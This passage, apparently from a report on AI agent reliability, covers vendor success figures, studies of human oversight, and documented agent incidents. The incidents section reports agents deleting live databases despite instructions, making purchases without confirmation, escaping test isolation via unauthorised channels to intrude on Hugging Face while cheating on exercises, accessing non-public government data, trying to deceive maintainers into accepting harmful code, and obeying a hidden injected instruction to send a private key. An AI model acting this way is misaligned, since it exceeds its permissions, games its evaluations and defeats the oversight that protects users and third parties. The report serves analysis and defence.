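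The press release also describes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which can make the forecast look like a survey result. The poll asked how much their organisations had invested in agents. Of the respondents, 19% reported significant investment, 42% conservative investment and 8% none, while the rest were waiting or unsure. None of these answers is about cancellation. Within a week, TechCentral.ie's *Gartner* (2025) carried a headline that almost half of agentic AI projects flop, which presented a prediction about 2027 as a current fact. Despite forecasting cancellations, Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028.

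The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put such a tool into production with a lasting effect on productivity or profit.

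By those figures, a quarter of the organisations that reached a pilot succeeded (5 out of 20), and the other 95% includes many that never tried one. The report added to the confusion by also describing the 5% as a share of pilots. The data are real, but they come from a small, non-random sample and depend on what interviewees considered a success. They concern generative AI tools in general, and the report gives a much higher adoption rate, about 40%, for general-purpose chat products.

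Ivanova reports a similar figure from a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI services. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. The figure for returns reflects executives' opinions and depends on how much was promised. A project that was supposed to save $10 million but saved $6 million counts as a failure, even though the company might be pleased with it.

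The "37% gap" between agents' performance in the laboratory and in deployment could mean that their success rate falls by 37 percentage points, such as from 80% to 43%, or that they lose about 37% of their successes, such as when the rate falls from 80% to 50%. Measuring such a gap would require running the same agent on comparable tasks in both settings and judging success the same way. The figure should carry no weight unless whoever quotes it can name the agents, the tasks and both scores. Comparisons that give these details, such as METR's study of maintainers, find gaps that vary by model and kind of work, so no single percentage could describe them all.

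### When vendors report their own failures

Some of the most useful evidence against agents comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's audits discredited two tests on which its own models scored well. Anthropic described how its shopkeeping agent lost money. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the finished product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

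The announcement uses the old product's bad result to advertise the new one. This does not make the 48% less credible, since a company gains little by exaggerating the faults of something it has sold. The 0% needs more support, because even after 100 clean runs, for example, the true rate could be as high as 3%. OpenAI also designed the test after an incident with its own agents, so Astra's developers knew what kind of misbehaviour to train against. Outsiders could test whether the improvement carries over to different tasks.

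A company that chose the vendor with the fewest published failures would often end up with the one that had tested or disclosed the least. Staufer and colleagues found documented security incidents or concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. Yet Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight of their safety categories. Manus, which also had a known incident or concern, had information in just one.

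### What a buyer should ask for

Suppose a vendor tells the shop in the refund example that its agent resolves 90% of customer requests. In the vendor's records, 1,000 customers wrote in, and the software sent 300 straight to a person because their requests looked complicated. The agent closed 630 of the remaining 700, which is 90%. But 63 of those customers wrote again within a week about the same problem, so the agent settled only 567 of the 1,000 requests, or about 57%. Both percentages are correct, but the shop needs the lower one to plan its staffing.

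A vendor that has measured its product properly should be able to supply the following facts:

- **The cases.** How many there were, where they came from, which ones the vendor left out and why.
- **The meaning of success.** Whether a case counted when the agent closed it, when the customer was satisfied, or when someone checked the payment and found it correct.
- **The attempts.** How many times the agent tried each case, whether the score is an average or the best result, and how many settings the vendor tried before choosing one.
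- **The configuration.** The model version, instructions, tools, permissions and reasoning effort, and whether the buyer will get the same ones at the quoted price.
- **Human help.** How often a person approved, corrected or completed the work, and who employed that person.
- **The failures.** What the worst ones cost, how the vendor noticed them, and how many wrong actions nobody could reverse.
- **The comparison.** What staff achieved on the same mix of cases, including the time they now spend checking the agent.
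- **The tester.** Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the agent could have seen the answers.

Outside evaluators already publish much of this. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the harness and hardware behind its scores, and the center's researchers first checked their set-up by reproducing a result that OpenAI had reported. These details let another team find out why it gets a different score, though they don't fix the test's broken tasks. If a vendor can't provide the facts, the shop can run the agent on a few hundred of its own closed cases, with payments switched off, and compare the results with what its clerks decided.

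## Studies of human oversight

Many deployers rely on a person to catch their agent's errors. That person must be able to see an error, recognise it and act before it does harm. In experiments from 2026, people supervising agents often examined faulty work and accepted it.

### What a person can see from each position

A person can supervise an agent at several points, shown here for the refund desk.

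| Position | What the clerk sees | What the clerk can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and limits | The policy, the tools and the £100 ceiling | Anything about a particular case |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | What the agent finds, and the details it fills in later |
| Approving an action | One payment, with its amount and order number | An earlier mistake that led to this payment |
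| Watching | Each action as it happens | Errors that look normal or pass too quickly |
| Inspecting the result | The closed case and the letter to the customer | Unstated assumptions and records the agent never opened |
| Investigating afterwards | The logs, the complaint and the accounts | Little, if the logs are complete, but the money has gone |

Suppose the agent plans to find the order, check the policy and refund the price. A clerk who approves this sound plan cannot catch a wrong refund amount, because the agent has not chosen the amount yet. If the clerk approves the payment instead, they see the £40 but not the other kettle order that the agent passed over.

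Some products offer several of these positions at once. Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser, lets its user edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely and lose track of what it is doing. They also found automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) connects this research to agents.

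People who oversee AI agents also seem likely to lose practice and pay less attention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described becoming "mindless" once the system was clearly doing a good job. Time pressure is less of a problem with agents. An operator in a chemical plant may have only minutes to respond to a fault, whereas a programmer can leave an agent's code unused until someone has read it.

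Unlike most older machines, language-model agents also produce fluent explanations of their work, and a supervisor may judge the explanation instead of the work.

### Six programming tasks with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. Each program had to pass automatic checks whose contents participants could not see. The researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functionality.

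The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code. For each participant, the code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, and the checks failed, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

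| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
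| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence barely changed from task to task, although the success rate ranged from 8% to 75%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts in which they left the defect in place.

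Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants exercised behavioural oversight by doing more than the required checks. In 23 attempts, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. In 40, they tested for a specific risk, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five cases, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

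The billing task shows why general checks are not enough. The supplied example ran correctly, and so would a test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect by testing, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero.

Time spent was a better sign of effective oversight than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also typed for a smaller share of the time, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, mainly when the researchers compared one person's ratings across tasks. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate effective oversight.

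Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and their confidence stayed about the same. Practice may explain some of the gain.

A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

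The 39% rate applies to these six defects and would differ for others. The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. But four of every six programs contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a clerk whose agent errs once in fifty cases. The earlier refund calculation assumed a clerk catches 80% of errors. At 39%, review would prevent about half as much loss.

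### Checking an agent's answers

People had similar trouble overseeing agents on ordinary web tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each. In one, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, the results were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes.

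In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw text with links to evidence, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

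For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but a deployer should not assume that a clearer log helps its staff catch more mistakes.

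### How developers supervise agents at work

Outside the laboratory, people choose how much of an agent's work to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of the developers used agents every day, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some listed files that the agent must never delete or maintained a page of standing instructions, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely alone, because it made inconsistent technical decisions in different parts of a project.

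The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They usually stepped in because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway was often unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the checking came afterwards, and it was laborious. The developers had not written the code, so they understood it less well, and each correction by the agent could change other parts that they then had to reread. They used four shortcuts:

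- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

The developers also checked more when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. A third had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line but admitted they were not a good judge of Go code.

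Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That view is reasonable for a demonstration, but the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* would have survived several of these shortcuts, because they passed the tests and a plan would not have revealed them. The researchers did not examine the developers' code, so the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. These developers mostly assigned small tasks, and watching may be more common on longer ones.

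### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They note that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge an agent's actions as it runs. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done and faces more material than anyone can read. After many requests for approval, users stop paying close attention. Their skills also decline because the agent does the work that used to maintain them.

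The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

There is good evidence that supervising agents overloads people's attention, but weaker evidence that it causes a lasting loss of skill. Much of the cited research concerns chatbots or older automation, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To test for skill loss directly, researchers would have to follow agent supervisors for months and measure whether they catch fewer errors over time.

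*Looks Fine to Me* offers some indirect evidence on whether using agents weakens oversight by eroding programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing skill would probably weaken oversight. But frequent users of agents did no worse than infrequent users, so there was no sign that use had already harmed them. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed such an effect.

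Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. Frequent users also did no better in *Looks Fine to Me*, which is slight evidence against adaptation. The second objection is that better displays would help. They partly agree, but say that displays cannot eliminate fatigue. They reject the third, that better training will make oversight unnecessary, because it depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

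### The dispute over full autonomy

If supervision is this weak, developers could limit how much autonomy they build into agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed products and research against 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brought both benefits and risks. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control, because an agent that creates new processes can exceed the limits people set. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and recommended systems that keep some human control.

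In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident shows the value of independent evidence as much as that of human judgement, since a person who had only the faulty display might have believed it.

The paper's definition is also hard to apply. Its table of agent levels classifies any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include many ordinary coding agents. Its text adds the words about constraints, so a coding agent confined to an isolated copy of a project might not qualify. An agent that writes no code but has an unlimited payment tool falls below full autonomy, yet it could still empty the refund account. A rule based on an agent's permissions would fit the danger better.

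According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over a system with general human-level abilities. But whether that control makes the system safer depends on how well people exercise it, which their paper does not measure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which shares two authors with that paper, gives reasons to doubt that people currently exercise control well. The two papers are consistent if the goal is better human control, but together they imply that a partly autonomous agent with an inattentive supervisor is less safe than it looks.

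### From approving steps to watching the run

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from its usage logs, arguing that experienced users can let an agent work and intervene when necessary instead of approving every step. The evidence against approving every step is fairly strong. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 user-study participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

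Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not made the command's effect clear. Some reports had both problems. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Because the collection includes only mishaps, it can't show how often approval prevented one.

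There is much less evidence that watching works better. The developers in the interviews seldom watched, and Magentic-UI's users wanted to do other things while it ran. In the aquarium task, one user noticed that the agent had ignored a discount for state residents only because they happened to look at the right moment. A person who is watching also needs enough time to intervene, and some actions, such as a refund, take only seconds.

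The strongest example in favor of monitoring is Sumner's port of Bun, in which he corrected the agents' instructions as they worked. Monitoring can reasonably replace step-by-step approval when, as in that project, automatic tests expose many failures and the supervisor can undo bad work before release. It would be little better than approval at the refund desk, where a clerk would watch payments scroll past instead of clicking "approve".

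### Designs with measured support

Some designs reduce the damage an agent can do even when its supervisor isn't alert. One lets the agent act freely inside an isolated environment, where mistakes are easier to contain or undo, and requires it to ask permission only for actions that reach outside. Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That figure doesn't measure harm, and the protection depends on someone setting up the environment correctly.

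*Options, Not Clicks* tested a related idea, limiting "Always Allow" to actions within a specific boundary. In the ordinary version, "Always Allow" gave unrestricted permission to use the tool. With the limit, a careless click authorised less, even if nobody read the request more carefully.

Evidence also supports the use of independent checks. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily recognised blatant defects when a failed check told them what was wrong. But a check helps only with the requirements it covers, and an agent's review of its own code is not an independent check. For refunds, a separate program could compare each payment with the original order and show the clerk any mismatch, including a second order for the same product.

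An agent that asks when it is unsure can direct a person's attention to the cases that need it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, about a quarter fewer. A likely reason is that the second system gave better signals about which cases it might get wrong.

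Half the participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, preferably all at once. A question only helps, however, if the agent can use the answer. One user learned from the agent's question that residents paid less and asked for that price, but the agent failed to apply it. Agents also can't ask about mistakes they don't detect, and the confidence scores in the Princeton tests show that some agents detect their mistakes poorly.

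Other oversight designs for agents are still mostly proposals. A system could request approval only for actions it judges risky, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no commercial product that does this. Users could write their own permission rules, although *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the main alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

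*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes many changes to the supervisor's job, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also suggests having people record their own decision before they see the agent's. Researchers have found that similar techniques can reduce overreliance on AI systems that give advice, but that users may dislike them. The techniques' effect on people supervising agents for months is unknown.

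It also proposes planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisor catches. A shop could do this cheaply by adding 50 wrong refunds to the clerk's queue over several weeks and blocking those payments. If the clerk caught 20, the catch rate would be 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. The shop could then use its own rate instead of an assumed 80% to decide which refunds are worth reviewing.

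## Incidents caused by autonomous actions

Some errors get past an agent's limits and its supervisor and cause damage. Agents have destroyed data they had permission to change, spent money without asking, and entered other organisations' computer systems while pursuing a task. Accounts of these incidents come mostly from the people affected, the press and the companies that ran the agents, and they sometimes conflict.

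### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with a coding agent from Replit, whose customers write and run software in a web browser. The agent could change the product's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, and had told the agent 11 times in plain language not to change anything. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on agent accidents, the agent decided that the cleanest fix was to recreate the database tables. Doing so destroyed more than 1,200 records.

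Lemkin described the episode publicly as it unfolded. The agent told him it could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the stronger measure because it works even when the agent misreads or ignores an instruction.

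A startup called PocketOS lost its live database in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the database, and the backups were lost too. The Russian news outlet RIAMO reports that the agent also ignored safety instructions.

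Some details of the PocketOS case are in doubt. Smith writes that the key was for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions what appears to be the same deletion, but says the data was hosted by another cloud company, Railway. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, although Cursor is a separate company that uses Anthropic's models. All three report that the deletion took nine seconds, which would have left a person watching almost no chance to stop it.

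In the third case, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. Kiro had the permissions of a human operator. @IT reports that Kiro decided to delete the live environment and rebuild it, and that Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's Chinese regions.

Amazon disputed this account after the Financial Times reported the disruption in February 2026. It blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The engineer's permissions did make the deletion possible, but a human engineer with the same permissions would be unlikely to fix a minor bug by deleting the whole environment, so the agent's choice was also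 a cause.

The damage from such a mistake depends on whether the files are backed up. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes, and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox. @IT reports that in December 2025 a Claude Code user asked the agent to tidy up an old project, and that it permanently erased data across the user's whole home folder, including stored passwords.

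In a Swedish case from October 2026, it is unclear whether an AI agent caused the loss of a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server, and that the agent deleted the season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Both sides agree that the files are gone and that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but re-editing it has delayed the show from November to some time in 2027.

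### A dozen eggs

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed and said it was working on improvements.

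The harm was trivial, but Operator's safeguard depended on the model recognising that an action needed approval. If a model fails to recognise this, it never asks the user. A check in the payment software, like the refund desk's £100 limit, doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards. It had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then went to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public data as well as non-public data that nobody had authorised it to obtain.

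OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept any access. The agent did read some internal files and leave a small test file on the server.

The delay in reporting the breach caused at least as much anger as the breach itself. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

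At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response was "not good enough". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". They were accidental in that nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in, but the agent did not find the portal by chance, since it had already tried to access another institution's non-public data.

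Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with incomplete information, and was reviewing runs back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had also begun monitoring training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. Kwon said this had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about a different breach within 48 hours. An Anthropic executive told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

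Forlini (2026) reported on 16 October that OpenAI had disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data, and had labelled two of them "critical". Again, months had passed before the company discovered or disclosed them. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was also searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for further cases.

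### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI still considers the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, its most severe case. OpenAI had given agents a series of difficult cybersecurity exercises to test its models' abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared messages through an unauthorised channel, reached the internet, and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that roughly 700 agents were involved.

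OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to cheating by the agents, which were searching other companies' systems for answers to their exercises. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have earned full marks, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. They kept looking because they wrongly believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found the answer.

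The agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, and some private test data became public. OpenAI says the intrusion did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later. One of its teams had noticed agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

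Since then OpenAI has isolated its tests more strictly, delayed some training, and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

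### Tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

Anthropic asked Claude to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, and told it that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, software that Claude released ran on 15 computers belonging to outsiders.

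The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and kept going. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped when it realised its target was real, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. This may mean newer models behave better, but Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

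Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, contacted the organisations four days later, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says its first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has since searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

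Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the test conditions had misled Claude. According to Tom's Guide, Meta and Google also traced their incidents to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Misleading test conditions are a convincing explanation for a model that treats its environment as a simulation throughout, but a much weaker one for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the systems as real. In two runs, however, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

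### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

An agent can also cause harm by following instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, web page or file. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email as text, and it may follow the wrong one. @IT describes a case, reported by the security company Kaspersky, in which an OpenClaw agent authorised to read email followed a hidden instruction in one message and sent a private key to an outsider. Deployers can limit the harm by keeping secrets away from any agent that reads outside material, and by having separate software check whatever the agent tries to send or pay. Telling the model to ignore hidden instructions is less dependable, because the model still has to distinguish them from the user's request.

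### Ten runs out of 122

Almost none of these reports give the number of runs that went well. *Incident Report*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is an exception. In July 2026, AISI ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

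The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had neither authorised nor explicitly forbidden the agents to target anyone outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but one of them refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

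AISI's report also makes it possible to compare the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions could be from about 4% to 14% overall and from about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5. The uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single connected effort.

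The conditions also raised the rate of misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not know whether or when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

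On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has since decided to restrict internet access in these tests, monitor them as they run and check that the intended solution works. It also plans a review by METR.

Anthropic's search found successful break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. That is about 0.004%, roughly 2,000 times lower than AISI's 8%, mainly because the two figures measure different things. AISI counted break-in attempts, including failed ones, during one hard challenge where agents knew they could use the internet. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across many kinds of test. In the three cases it found, it had told its models that they had no internet access. Neither rate applies to a company whose agent answers customers with its normal safeguards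 on.

### What would have prevented the damage

In several cases, an ordinary precaution would probably have been enough.

| Case | Tighter permissions | A separate backup | A person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it | Would have limited the harm | Would probably have prevented it |
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it | Would have limited the harm | Would probably have prevented it |
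| AWS and Kiro | Would have prevented it | Might have shortened the outage | Would probably have prevented it |
| Operator's eggs | Would have prevented it | No help | Would have prevented it |
| Medicare portal | Would have helped, but the agent needed the web | No help | No one was there to ask |
| Hugging Face | Limits existed, but agents got around them | No help | No one was there to ask |
| Anthropic's tests | Would have prevented it | No help | No one was there to ask |

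These are judgements rather than findings. Backups are useful when an agent deletes something, but they can't undo the exposure of private data.

RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* summarises research by Cyera, a data-security company. Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands. Cyera concludes that requiring a person to approve irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases.

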